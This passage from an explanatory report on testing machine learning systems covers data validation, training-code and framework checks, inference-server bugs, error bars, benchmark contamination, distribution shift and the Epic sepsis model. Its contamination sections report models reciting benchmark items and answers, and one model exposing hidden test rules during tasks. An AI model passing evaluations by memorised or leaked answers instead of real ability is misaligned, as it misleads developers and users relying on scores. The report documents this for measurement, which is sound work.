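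Menzies and colleagues then examined 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had recorded when each defect arose, when they removed it and how long the work took. The median coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix if found in code review, 13 minutes in system testing and 16 in acceptance testing, the last check before delivery. Mistakes in requirements took 13 minutes to fix if found in the first review and 24 in system testing. The only statistically clear increase was for planning mistakes, which took 8 minutes to fix in an early review and three times as long, 24 minutes, in unit testing.

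These projects were mostly small, with a median of six people working for 61 days. All of them used the Team Software Process, which emphasises finding defects early and was developed at the institute that employed two of the researchers. The records also stop at delivery, so they don't show the cost of fixing defects after release. Menzies and colleagues reply that the older charts show increases of up to 100 times even before delivery, and that their data contain nothing similar, which is a good argument against that part of the charts.

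ACCU's *Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* analyses 7,000 defects from a single project and finds that the time to fix one grew roughly with the square root of the number of phases it had survived. This suggests a moderate effect, since a defect found four phases late would take about twice as long to fix as one found one phase late.

*On the costs and profit of software defect prediction* (2019) also lists costs beyond repair time for a defect that reaches customers, including lost revenue, contract penalties, distributing the patch and testing everything again. These costs vary too much between products for a single multiplier to describe them. A team can order its tests without one, because the only cost in the *c*/*q* rule is that of running the tests, and the rule would hold even if every repair cost the same.

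*Early-Stage Quality Assurance in Annotation Pipelines* (Kothari, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2026) applies the claim to a machine learning task, labelling images and video. Typically, a model draws boxes around objects, annotators correct them and reviewers check the result. The paper cites the old multipliers but states that it has not tested whether they apply to labelling.

Their own model supports the more modest conclusion that running an extra automatic check early saves labour but doesn't improve the labels, unless the check works better at that point. Suppose the first model gets 15% of boxes wrong, annotators catch 60% of those errors and reviewers catch half of the rest, leaving 3%. An extra check that catches half of the errors reaching it will cut this to 1.5%, whether it runs before the annotators or after the reviewers. If the check raises many false alarms, running it early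 may even add work.

Finding a mistake late is clearly worse than finding it early when a team has to throw away work built on it, as often happens in training. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of training SmolLM3, mentions a "subtle tensor parallelism bug", and *Smol Training Playbook Reading Note* (2025) gives the details. The team had split the model across several processors, which should have started from different random seeds but all received the same one. The team noticed that the model was doing worse than expected only after it had processed a trillion of its planned 11 trillion tokens (the word fragments a language model learns from). The fix was to add each processor's number to the seed, but the team had to restart the whole run. Menzies and colleagues counted developers' minutes, and by that measure this was probably a quick repair.

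## What can tests of data, training code and frameworks catch?

Component tests check the data, the learning program or the framework directly for faults such as SmolLM3's repeated random seed. Many of these tests take seconds to run.

### Data

Developers can check data against a *schema*, a written list of what each feature should look like. The insurer's schema might require every claim to have an amount and one of six policy types. *The ML Test Score*, a 2017 checklist by Breck, Cai and other Google engineers, suggests computing statistics from the training data and then correcting them with common knowledge, such as that an adult is between one and ten feet tall. It adds that writing the expectations down before looking at the data may help, because people tend to accept whatever they see there as normal.

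Zinkevich, Polyzotis and colleagues (2019), in *Data Validation for Machine Learning*, describe the system that Google built to run such checks automatically:

1. When a batch of data arrives, the system computes statistics for every feature, such as how many examples have it and how often each value occurs.
2. It compares these statistics with the schema. It can draft the schema from earlier data, and engineers then correct the draft.
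3. If something doesn't match, it sends the engineers an alert with the name of the feature and the unexpected values. They repair the data or, if the insurer has simply started selling a seventh type of policy, update the schema.
4. It compares the batch with earlier batches, and the training data with the data that the live model receives.
5. It generates artificial examples that the schema allows and runs the training code on them. If the code takes the logarithm of the claim amount and the schema allows an amount of zero, the run exposes the conflict.

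Step 4 needs a measure of how far two batches differ. For a feature with a fixed set of values, the system takes the largest change in any one value's share:

d(p, q) = max<sub>i</sub> |p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|

Here p<sub>i</sub> and q<sub>i</sub> are the shares of value *i* in the two batches. If hospital claims rise from 30% to 38% of the total and no other share changes by more, d is 0.08. A team that had set its limit at 0.05 would get an alert. A standard significance test works less well, because with millions of examples it flags differences far too small to matter.

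Training data and live data can differ even when the world stays the same, because separate programs often prepare them. The training program may be flexible but slow, while the live one may have been rewritten for speed. Engineers call the resulting mismatch *training/serving skew*. To detect it, Breck and colleagues recommend recording a sample of live inputs, each with an identifier, so that a team can compare the features computed live with those computed for training. The two sets of values should be identical for the same input.

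Zinkevich and colleagues found a mismatch of this kind at one Google product. A text feature was lower case in the live data but camel case, with capitals inside words, in the training data. A model treats the two spellings as different values, so it could not apply what it had learned about that feature to the live data. The team converted the training data to lower case, and the model measurably improved. Another team, which was moving to a new machine learning platform, learned from the checks that a significant fraction of its training data lacked some features. It traced the gap to a bug in the program that generated the data.

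If the limits are too tight, engineers get so many alerts that they stop reading them. Shankar, Fawaz and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic and Precise Data Validation for Machine Learning*, tested a newer method at a large technology company. Its precision, the share of alerts that pointed to a real problem, averaged 2.1 times that of an earlier method.

Wrong labels are much harder to find this way. A claim that deserved approval still fits the schema if a clerk labels it "refer". Ben Braiek and Khomh call manual labelling error-prone. If one clerk referred every claim in a batch, that would probably trigger an alert in step 4, but scattered mistakes would not. To estimate how common such mistakes are, the insurer would need a second clerk to label a sample of claims without seeing the original decisions.

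### Training code

A faulty learning program usually still produces a model, but a worse one. For example, if the code never updates one layer of a neural network, that layer keeps its random starting values. Training adjusts the other layers to compensate, and the error on the training data falls much as it should. Ben Braiek and Khomh point out that there is also no oracle for the finished parameters, meaning no known correct values to check them against.

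Developers can, however, test the program on a single small batch of examples before training starts. An untrained classifier with *C* classes should give each class a probability of about 1/*C*. The usual *loss*, a number that measures how wrong the outputs are, is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the right class, so it should start near ln *C*, which is 0.69 for the insurer's two classes. If the loss starts at 5, there is probably a mistake in how it is calculated or in the model's starting values.

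The developers then train on this one batch over and over. A large network should be able to memorise eight claims, so the loss should fall close to zero. If it doesn't, the program may be failing to update the parameters. This test can't show whether the labels are correct, since a network can memorise wrong decisions as easily as right ones.

A third check covers *gradients*, which the program computes at each training step to work out how to change each parameter to reduce the loss. Training can't improve a parameter that has no gradient. Developers can run one training step and confirm that every layer received a gradient and that the parameters changed.

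*torchtest2* (Gwardys, 2026) packages 18 such checks for PyTorch models in a tool that runs with one command. One check replaces the first example in a batch with a copy of the second and tests whether the outputs for the other examples stay the same. It exposed a real bug in GCViT, an image model in the timm library. The model's prediction for one picture depended on the other pictures in the batch.

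Gwardys also inserted 17 kinds of silent bug into healthy models, including 191 from model families not used to develop the tool. On these unfamiliar models, the tool detected 78% of the inserted bugs, compared with 40% for the checks in an older library and 48% for a monitor that runs during training. Few bugs from real projects were within its scope. Of 46 such bugs, 28 reproduced from the programming forum Stack Overflow and 18 from a separate collection of training errors, only six were of a kind that any test of the model before training could catch. The 78% therefore applies to the kinds of bug Gwardys inserted, which are a small part of what goes wrong.

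The 18 training errors come from the work on TrainCheck, a tool that takes the opposite approach. It records training runs known to be good, infers rules that hold for all of them, and checks new runs against those rules. According to Gwardys, it detected 18 of 20 real silent errors within one training step. But it needs a good run to learn from, which a developer writing a new kind of model doesn't have yet.

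The one-batch checks can miss bugs like one from October 2024 that affected gradient accumulation. Developers often use this method when a large batch doesn't fit in memory. They split the batch into pieces, add up the gradients and update the model once. Four pieces of 8 examples should give exactly the same result as one batch of 32, as muellerzr (2024) explains in *PyTorch, Gradient Accumulation, and the dreaded lack of reproducability*. Hugging Face's *Fixing Gradient Accumulation* (2024) acknowledges that the results did not match in its widely used training program.

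The cause was an average of averages. Let piece *k* contain *n*<sub>k</sub> tokens with a total loss of *S*<sub>k</sub>, and let there be *G* pieces:

- correct loss: (S<sub>1</sub> + … + S<sub>G</sub>) / (n<sub>1</sub> + … + n<sub>G</sub>)
- faulty loss: (S<sub>1</sub>/n<sub>1</sub> + … + S<sub>G</sub>/n<sub>G</sub>) / G

If one piece has 10 tokens and a total loss of 20, and another has 90 tokens and a total loss of 90, the correct loss is 110/100, or 1.1. The faulty formula gives 1.5, because each token in the short piece counts nine times as much as one in the long piece. The formulas agree when the pieces are equally long, so a test on toy texts of equal length would have passed. Gradients still reached every layer and the loss still fell, so checks for those would have passed too. Unsloth, a company that makes training software, confirmed the cause by removing the division, after which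 the loss curves with and without accumulation matched.

That comparison works only if a rerun gives the same result when nothing has changed. Breck and colleagues recommend making training reproducible so that an engineer who speeds up the feature code can retrain and check that the model is identical. Reproducible training is often impossible with neural networks, even with fixed random seeds, because parallel processes may handle the data in a different order each time. The engineer then has to measure how much two runs with the same code and data differ, and look for a larger difference after the change.

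### Frameworks

A fault in a framework can affect every model built with it. To find one without knowing the right answer, testers use *differential testing*, running the same computation on two independent libraries and comparing the outputs. CRADLE, an early tool of this kind, ran trained models on three libraries. Zhang and colleagues report that it found 104 inconsistencies and 12 bugs. *Muffin* (2022) points out that CRADLE compared only the predictions of existing models, so it could not find library faults that arise during training. *A Review on Oracle Issues in Machine Learning* (2021) credits a successor, Audee, with 26 previously unknown bugs. The same review notes that not all discrepancies come from faults in the library, so someone still has to investigate each one.

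*Testing Deep Learning Library APIs via Cross-Framework Differential Fuzzing* (Duan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) compares functions across seven libraries. Its tool first matches functions that do the same job under different names, such as PyTorch's "clamp" and TensorFlow's "clip_by_value", which both keep numbers within a range. It confirms each match on ordinary inputs, then tries unusual ones, including infinities and extremely large values. The researchers reproduced 72 discrepancies, including four crashes. Developers have confirmed 25 of the discrepancies and fixed 23 of those.

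An easier method is to run one library on two kinds of processor. Duan and colleagues tried this on 50 of their cases and found no disagreements, presumably because the mistake was in the function's logic and not in how a particular chip carried it out. Comparing libraries has a similar weakness, since two teams can make the same mistake.

### Compilers and inference servers

The software that runs a trained language model for its users can also have bugs. A compiler translates the model's operations into instructions for a particular chip, and an *inference server* such as vLLM or SGLang runs the model for many users at once. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) examined 929 bugs in five such programs and found that over 35% had symptoms other than a crash. *Beyond Microservices* (2026) cites an analysis of vLLM and Hugging Face's Transformers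 library in which existing tests had missed most of the bugs.

*Ekka* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a fault in vLLM that lowered the score of Google's Gemma 3 model on one benchmark by nearly 30% without any warning. When asked to add up a food order, the model answered $100 on the faulty server and $29 on a reference implementation. Developers spent months on wrong explanations before finding that the server was misusing a technique that limits a layer to the most recent part of the text.

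Ekka automates this search by comparing the server with the reference one component at a time. Small differences are normal, because both programs round their numbers, so the tool computes

R = ‖X<sub>T</sub> − Y<sub>R</sub>‖ / (‖X<sub>R</sub> − Y<sub>R</sub>‖ + ε)

where X<sub>T</sub> is the output of the server's component, X<sub>R</sub> is the reference's output at the same low precision, Y<sub>R</sub> is the reference's output at full precision, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A ratio near 1 means that the server is no further off than rounding would explain. The tool looks for the earliest component after which the ratio stays high. On a set of real errors it named the right cause at the first attempt 80% of the time, for about $30 a case, and it also diagnosed four new errors that the developers confirmed.

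*Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) describes a similar tool, TTrace, for training spread over many processors. It also describes TrainVerify, which goes further by proving that the plan for dividing up the work is mathematically equivalent to the original model. The proof does not cover bugs in the software that carries out the plan.

Compiler faults can be even harder to reproduce. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes one that affected its Claude models in August and September 2025. A language model writes by computing a probability for each possible next token and choosing among the most likely ones. On Google's TPU chips, a fast approximate routine for finding those tokens could miss them entirely, but only with some batch sizes and model setups. Whether the fault appeared also depended on which operations ran before it and whether engineers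 had switched on debugging tools.

Anthropic had added a workaround for a related problem in December 2024, and it had been hiding the bug. Engineers removed the workaround in August because they thought they had fixed the underlying cause. The company's benchmarks did not reveal the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Comparing two kinds of chip exposed nothing in the cases that Duan and colleagues replayed. It could have exposed this bug if the testers had happened to try the right batch size, because the routine gave correct results on ordinary processors.

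### The ML Test Score and current practice

With so many possible tests, a team needs some way to decide whether it has done enough. Breck and colleagues offered a score based on 28 tests, seven in each of four groups. A team gets half a point for running a test by hand and documenting the result, and a full point for running it automatically and repeatedly. The final score is the lowest of the four group totals. Here is how the insurer might do:

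| Group | One of its seven tests | By hand | Automatic | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data | All code that creates features has tests | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Model development | Quality is good enough on every important slice of the data | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Infrastructure | Training is reproducible | 1 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Monitoring | Features match in training and live use | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

The insurer has earned 13 points but scores 0.5. On Google's scale, that means there may be serious holes in reliability, while a score above 5 is exceptional. More data tests would not raise the insurer's score, but automating its one monitoring test would double it.

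The engineers interviewed 36 Google teams and found that the least common check was the one for training/serving skew, which they considered perhaps the most important. One team discovered during its interview that a thousand-line file that created its features had no tests. The case for the scale rests on how well it matched people's impressions of Google's own systems, so we can't tell from a score of 5 how many failures the tests prevent. Teams that worked with images or sound felt that many of the data tests did not apply to them.

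More recent tools apply the same idea to language models. *Plumbline* (Wen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes one that Amazon uses to check the training of newly released models before its teams rely on them. The tool fills every parameter with an invalid value before loading a model, so any parameter the loading code skips is obvious. It also trains the model for one step at a learning rate of zero, which should change nothing, and checks that the exported model is identical to the original.

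To test the training step itself, the tool compares the gradient *g* with the gradient *g*<sub>ref</sub> from a trusted implementation:

s = ‖g − g<sub>ref</sub>‖ / ‖g<sub>ref</sub>‖

The check fails if *s* is more than four times the normal noise. Wen and colleagues measure that noise by repeating an unchanged run and by running the reference at lower precision, and use the larger figure. If repeated runs differ by 0.5% and lower precision makes a difference of 1%, the limit is 4%. In September and October 2026 the tool found 61 problems across three frameworks and five models, 32 of them silent.

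Agents have further parts that a team can test separately. If the insurer's agent looks up policies, a developer can check that each request to the lookup tool contains a valid policy number, that a search for "dental cover" retrieves the dental clause, and that the program inserts the right claim into the prompt. These checks are quick because each has a definite right answer. But a failed check doesn't always mean that the part under test is faulty. Gu and colleagues list broken tool calls among the symptoms of faults in inference servers, so a developer could spend days rewriting a prompt when the fault is in the server.

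### When every part passes

Zhang and colleagues describe low accuracy as typically a "composite effect" of the data, the learning program and the framework. Tests of each part can therefore all pass while the system fails. Tran and Dang (2026) report a clear case in *Cross-Stack Validation of Language-Model Training*. They trained the same small language model on medical questions with two independent sets of software, and the comparison exposed 17 faults. The most damaging was in the chat template, the layout that marks where a question ends and an answer begins. The training text used a generic layout instead of the one the model had originally learned.

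The template fault left the text readable and didn't involve the arithmetic, so tests of individual operations passed and every training metric looked normal. Correcting the template changed the loss on held-out data by 0.15, about 500 times as much as correcting two arithmetic faults, which changed it by 0.0003. Tran and Dang exposed the template fault by comparing the exact tokens that the two programs produced for the same record, and they recommend this comparison as one of the easiest useful checks.

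No single kind of test exposed all 17 faults. Four appeared only when the researchers controlled the training from languages such as Go and Rust, which manage memory or parallel work differently. The researchers used their development records to reconstruct which test found each fault, and they studied one small model, so the ratio of 500 may be unusual. Still, it suggests that the places where components meet deserve at least as much testing as the arithmetic.

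Faults between components also occur in live systems. In August 2025 Anthropic began mistakenly sending some requests for its Sonnet 4 model to servers set up for much longer texts. This affected 0.8% of requests at first, but a routine change to how work was spread across servers raised the share to 16% in the worst hour. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the fault, because it was in the routing.

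A model can also perform poorly when its data and code have no errors. If the amount, diagnosis and policy type don't contain enough information to decide a claim, the model will make too many mistakes even if the insurer's data satisfies the schema and its code is correct. The developers will learn this only when they score the trained model.

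## What does a score on held-out data establish?

The insurer's first model agreed with the clerk on 940 of 1,000 held-out claims. Suppose the developers change some settings and the new model gets 950 right. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes such a score as a "contract" about average performance on future data from the same source. The contract holds if the test claims are independent random draws from the claims the model will receive, nobody used them to build or choose the model, and their labels are right. Under those conditions, the true correctness E(h) is probably close to the score, and the developers can calculate how close.

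### The margin of error

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard formulas. When each of *n* items is simply right or wrong and the score is *s*, the standard error (the typical size of the error due to chance) is

SE = √( s(1 − s) / n )

The 95% confidence interval is *s* ± 1.96 × SE. For 950 right out of 1,000, SE is √(0.95 × 0.05 / 1,000), or 0.0069, and the interval is 95% plus or minus 1.35 percentage points. If the developers drew many sets of 1,000 claims and calculated an interval from each, about 95% would contain E(h). Halving the margin takes four times as many labelled claims. The formula does not work when the model makes no mistakes on the sample, because the margin is then zero.

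The new model's one-point lead over the old one is harder to interpret. Both models were tested on the same claims, so the developers can compare them claim by claim. Suppose the new model is right on 16 claims that the old one got wrong, and wrong on 6 that the old one got right, while the two do equally well on the other 978. The margin on the difference is then 0.92 points, so the lead is probably real. If the two scores had come from separate sets of claims, the margin would have been about 2 points, and the lead could easily have been luck. Miller recommends the paired comparison wherever it is practical.

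### Leakage and repeated use

*Leakage* means that information about the test answers reaches the model in a way that won't happen in use. If a hospital submits the same claim twice, a random split may put one copy in the training data and the other in the test data, so the model can get the test copy right just by having memorized the first. A column such as "date of payment" is worse because it is filled in only for claims the clerk has approved. The model can use it to predict the decision in testing, but the column is empty when a new claim arrives.

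Developers can also inflate a test score by using the test set to choose between models. Suppose they try 20 versions that all have a true accuracy of 95%. If the versions made unrelated mistakes, the highest-scoring one would score about 96.3% on average, and the developers would report an improvement that doesn't exist. The effect is usually smaller because versions of one model tend to share many mistakes. Developers avoid it by using the validation data to choose between versions.

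Language models are especially prone to leakage because they learn from text collected across the web, where people also publish benchmarks. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists several ways test items get into training data. Crawlers copy the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat its questions, and some developers add test items on purpose. Filters that look for matching word sequences can miss paraphrases.

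Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, measured the effect by training small language models on text containing between 0 and 3,162 copies of the MATH test set, which has 5,000 competition problems with solutions. Up to ten copies made little difference to the models' scores, but at around 100 copies the scores jumped to the maximum. Rewording the problems or changing the numbers brought the scores back down to almost zero, the same as for uncontaminated models. The contaminated models had memorised solutions without learning the mathematics. The threshold of 100 copies may not apply to commercial models, because the largest model tested had only 344 million parameters and larger models in the experiment gained more from the same number of copies.

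Contamination also occurs in models that companies have released. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) examined four base models, which are language models that haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. They counted another test item as leaked only if the model wrote out the complete question and reference answer, neither of which was in the input. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base reproduced 96% of HumanEval, a set of programming problems, including a spelling mistake in one solution. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base reproduced 9%.

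The researchers then recalculated the scores on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.2 to 68.6, moving it from first of the four models to last, while DeepSeek's fell only from 78.0 to 76.5. This correction is harsh, because a model that can recite a problem may also be able to solve it. ERNIE may therefore not be the weakest of the four, but its original average is poor evidence that it is the best. The method can also miss items that influenced a model even though the model can't recite them.

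OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a major benchmark, because of contamination. The benchmark consists of 500 tasks, mostly bug fixes, taken from public software projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes how researchers used one model to question three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All three reproduced the original fix or the exact wording of some tasks, and Google's Gemini 3 Flash needed only a task's identifier to do so.

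Keeping the tests hidden from the model during the task doesn't always help either. In one task, a model has to harmonise a tune in the style of Bach, and hidden tests check that each voice stays within a range the instructions don't mention. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro gave all four ranges correctly when asked to list its instructions. An automatic judge found signs of such hidden rules in its ordinary work on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3.

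### When the future differs from the test set

Even a test set that has not leaked may differ from the inputs a model later receives. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) showed in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* that even a small difference can matter. ImageNet is a collection of labelled photographs that researchers had used to compare image classifiers for almost a decade. Recht's team built a new test set of 10,000 images, following the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photos from the same website and a similar period, and gave labellers the same instructions. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points across a wide range of models, with the best model dropping from 83% to 72%.

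The researchers split the change in error rate into three parts. Let *S* and *S′* be the old and new test sets, *D* and *D′* the distributions they came from, and *L* the model's error rate on each:

L<sub>S</sub> − L<sub>S′</sub> = (L<sub>S</sub> − L<sub>D</sub>) + (L<sub>D</sub> − L<sub>D′</sub>) + (L<sub>D′</sub> − L<sub>S′</sub>)

With 10,000 images, chance accounts for about one point of the drop at most. Many people expected the main cause to be the tuning of models to the old test set, but the results don't fit that explanation. Recent models should then have lost the most, since their developers had had the longest to tune them, yet the better models lost slightly less, and each extra point on the old set was worth about 1.1 points on the new one. The remaining explanation is a difference between the two distributions. When the researchers kept only the easiest of their candidate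 images, accuracies returned almost exactly to their original levels.

The ranking of the models hardly changed. A developer who used the old test set to pick a classifier would have chosen well but overestimated its accuracy on the new photographs.

A recent comparison of coding agents shows drops of similar size. MaxxBench takes 89 tasks from an existing benchmark and changes their requirements or starting code. In a rerun for *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5% and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Because the tasks were altered rather than freshly sampled, some of the drop may come from harder tasks and some from familiarity with the originals. GSM1k, a 2024 set of school mathematics problems, is closer to what Recht and colleagues did because its makers wrote new problems to match an older set, GSM8k. According to *EsoLang-Bench* (2026), some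 models scored up to 8% lower on the new problems.

### Equal scores, different behaviour

Two models with the same held-out score can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs, even if they come from the same code and data. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure *underspecified* when it can return many models that score equally well but differ in other ways.

They illustrate the idea with epidemic forecasts. Let β be the rate at which an infected person infects others and *D* the number of days they stay infectious. Early on, cases grow at a rate of β − 1/*D*, and the early data can determine only this difference. For example, β = 0.3 with a ten-day illness and β = 1.2 with a one-day illness both give a growth rate of 0.2, so they fit the data from the first weeks equally well. But in the standard epidemic model, about 30% of the population are infected at the peak of the ten-day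 illness, compared with only 1.5% for the one-day illness.

To look for the same problem in neural networks, the researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, changing only the random seed. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the copies averaged 75.9% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. They then ran *stress tests*, which use inputs designed to probe a particular weakness. On heavily pixelated versions of the photographs, average accuracy fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on the ordinary photographs barely helped predict its score on the pixelated ones.

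The fall in the average is due to distribution shift, which would affect every copy. The wider spread indicates underspecification, because it means that a copy's performance on the stress test depended on an arbitrary choice of seed. How much the spread widens depends heavily on the stress test. On ObjectNet, a set of real photographs of objects in unusual settings, the standard deviation was only about 0.2 points.

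The researchers also trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions differed more on images from a type of camera that was missing from the training data than on the standard test set. There were only 287 such images, but a significance test suggested that the small sample didn't explain the extra spread. A hospital therefore can't assume that stress test results from last year's model apply to a retrained one, even if the held-out scores match.

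### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe response to infection that damages the organs, and patients are more likely to survive it if doctors treat it early. In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for health records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Epic had developed it on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model.

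Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold studied, the model flagged 6,971 patients but missed 1,709 of the 2,552 with sepsis. About one in eight of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Of the 843 sepsis patients it caught, 183 had not received antibiotics promptly, and these were the ones an alert could have helped most.

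Much of the gap came from the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Epic counted the cases that hospitals billed as sepsis and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the government's and left out scores that came after a clinician had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong and that the two sides defined sepsis differently. But a hospital wants to find the patients its clinicians have overlooked, and Epic's labels did a poor job of identifying those patients.

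The model also seems to have had a leak like the insurer's payment date. *Accuracy of Epic's sepsis model faces scrutiny*, in Becker's Hospital Review, covers a later Michigan study in which the model was 87% accurate when the researchers used predictions from the whole hospital stay. Accuracy fell to 62% for predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspected that some of the model's inputs reflected clinicians' own belief that the patient might have sepsis, and an alert adds little once a doctor has ordered tests for it.

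Epic defended the model in a statement to Healthcare IT News for *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, and recommended a higher alert threshold for doctors and nurses to reduce false alarms. A higher threshold would also have missed more cases, and it could not have improved the AUC, which doesn't depend on the threshold.

Epic began work on a second version in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study appeared, and released it in 2022. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports that Epic switched to the international definition of sepsis known as Sepsis-3. Hospitals can also tune the new model on their own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems and found AUCs of 0.82 to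 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same sites. This time Epic's own figures, 0.83 to 0.86, fell within the range the study found.

The new model's AUC may still be somewhat inflated, because clinicians saw its alerts, which may have prompted them to order the cultures and antibiotics that count towards the Sepsis-3 definition. Performance also varied between hospitals. To catch 60% of cases, one site had to set its alert threshold at 14 and another at 37, and between 74% and 87% of the patients flagged at those settings didn't have sepsis. The study didn't measure whether the model saved lives. As of August 2025, more than 100 health care organisations were still using the original version.

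### An average and its parts

A good overall score can hide poor performance on a particular group. Suppose 50 of the insurer's 1,000 test claims come from patients over 80, and the new model gets only 30 of them right. It gets 920 of the other 950 right, so the overall score is still 95%, even though the model gets 40% of the oldest patients' claims wrong. With so few claims, the margin of error for that group is nearly 14 points, so the insurer would need to label more claims from patients over 80 to estimate the error rate more precisely.

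In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) give a real example from running the second Epic model silently at a group of Boston-area hospitals. The AUC was 0.89 over all 198,494 encounters but 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department, who made up about three quarters of the sepsis cases. The overall figure was probably higher because 68% of the encounters were emergency visits by people who then went home. Hardly any of them had sepsis, and a model can easily rank most of them below a seriously ill patient, whereas doctors deciding whom to treat on a ward face harder comparisons.

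The result also depended on the definition of sepsis. For the same patients and scores, the AUC was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reports and 0.85 under the one used for public health surveillance.

### Error bars for language models

Developers of language models have often published scores without a margin of error. Miller observed in 2024 that the usual practice was to print the highest score in bold without checking whether the lead was statistically significant. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so a score of 85% has a margin of about 5.5 points, which is larger than many of the differences people report.

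The simple formula can also make the margin too small, because it assumes that the items are independent. Many language benchmarks ask several questions about one passage, and a model that misunderstands the passage may get them all wrong. The remedy is a *clustered* standard error:

SE<sub>clustered</sub> = √( SE² + (1/n²) · Σ<sub>c</sub> Σ<sub>i≠j</sub> (s<sub>i,c</sub> − s̄)(s<sub>j,c</sub> − s̄) )

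Here s̄ is the average score and s<sub>i,c</sub> is the score on question *i* in cluster *c*. The added term is positive when the model tends to get questions in the same cluster right or wrong together. Suppose the insurer's 1,000 claims came from 200 patients with five claims each, and the model got each patient's claims either all right or all wrong. The insurer would effectively have 200 observations, and the margin would be 3 points instead of 1.35. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that accounting for clustering tripled the standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34.

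Language models add another source of noise, because they usually choose their words partly at random. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for these calculations, warns that two runs of the same model can differ by more than the published gap between two models. Testers can reduce this noise by asking each question *K* times and averaging the results. The variance of the final score is then

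( Var(x) + E[σ²]/K ) / n

where Var(x) measures how much difficulty varies between questions and E[σ²] how much the model's score varies on the same question. In an example of Miller's in which difficulty is spread evenly, asking twice cuts the variance by a third, but even unlimited repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds. Beyond that, the testers need more questions.

Some research papers now have to address these points. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) includes a checklist with questions about whether the main results have error bars, how the bars were calculated, and which sources of variation they cover.

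Error bars don't account for grading mistakes. Schaeffer and colleagues found that a bug in a widely used evaluation program made it score the MATH benchmark's own reference solutions at only about 70%. After giving up SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after finding similar problems. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates, based on an audit by software engineers and AI agents, that about 30% of the newer benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct solutions, and others have tests that accept incomplete ones.

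## How can a model be tested when the right answer is unknown?

Scoring a model on held-out data requires a label for every item. The insurer could generate a million plausible claims overnight, but a clerk labelling one a minute would need about eight years to finish. Some tasks also have no single right answer. If a model writes letters explaining why the insurer refused a claim, many different letters could be acceptable. Testers call the difficulty of judging outputs in such cases the *oracle problem*. They have several substitutes for a labelled answer, but all of them raise some false alarms and miss some faults.

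### Metamorphic relations

One substitute is a metamorphic relation, such as the insurer's rule about changing the claimant's name. Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025), in *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, write such rules as

R<sub>i</sub>(x<sub>1</sub>, x<sub>2</sub>) ⇒ R<sub>o</sub>(f(x<sub>1</sub>), f(x<sub>2</sub>))

In words, if the inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are related in a certain way, the model's outputs for them must be related in a certain way too. A *violation* is a pair of inputs for which the first relation holds but the second doesn't.

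*LGMT* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies this to logical reasoning. Suppose a model is given the premises that all birds can fly and that Tweety is a bird, and accepts the conclusion that Tweety can fly. The tester then replaces the first premise with a logical equivalent, "Anything that cannot fly is not a bird." If the model now rejects the conclusion, one of its two answers must be wrong, and the tester has found a fault without an answer key.

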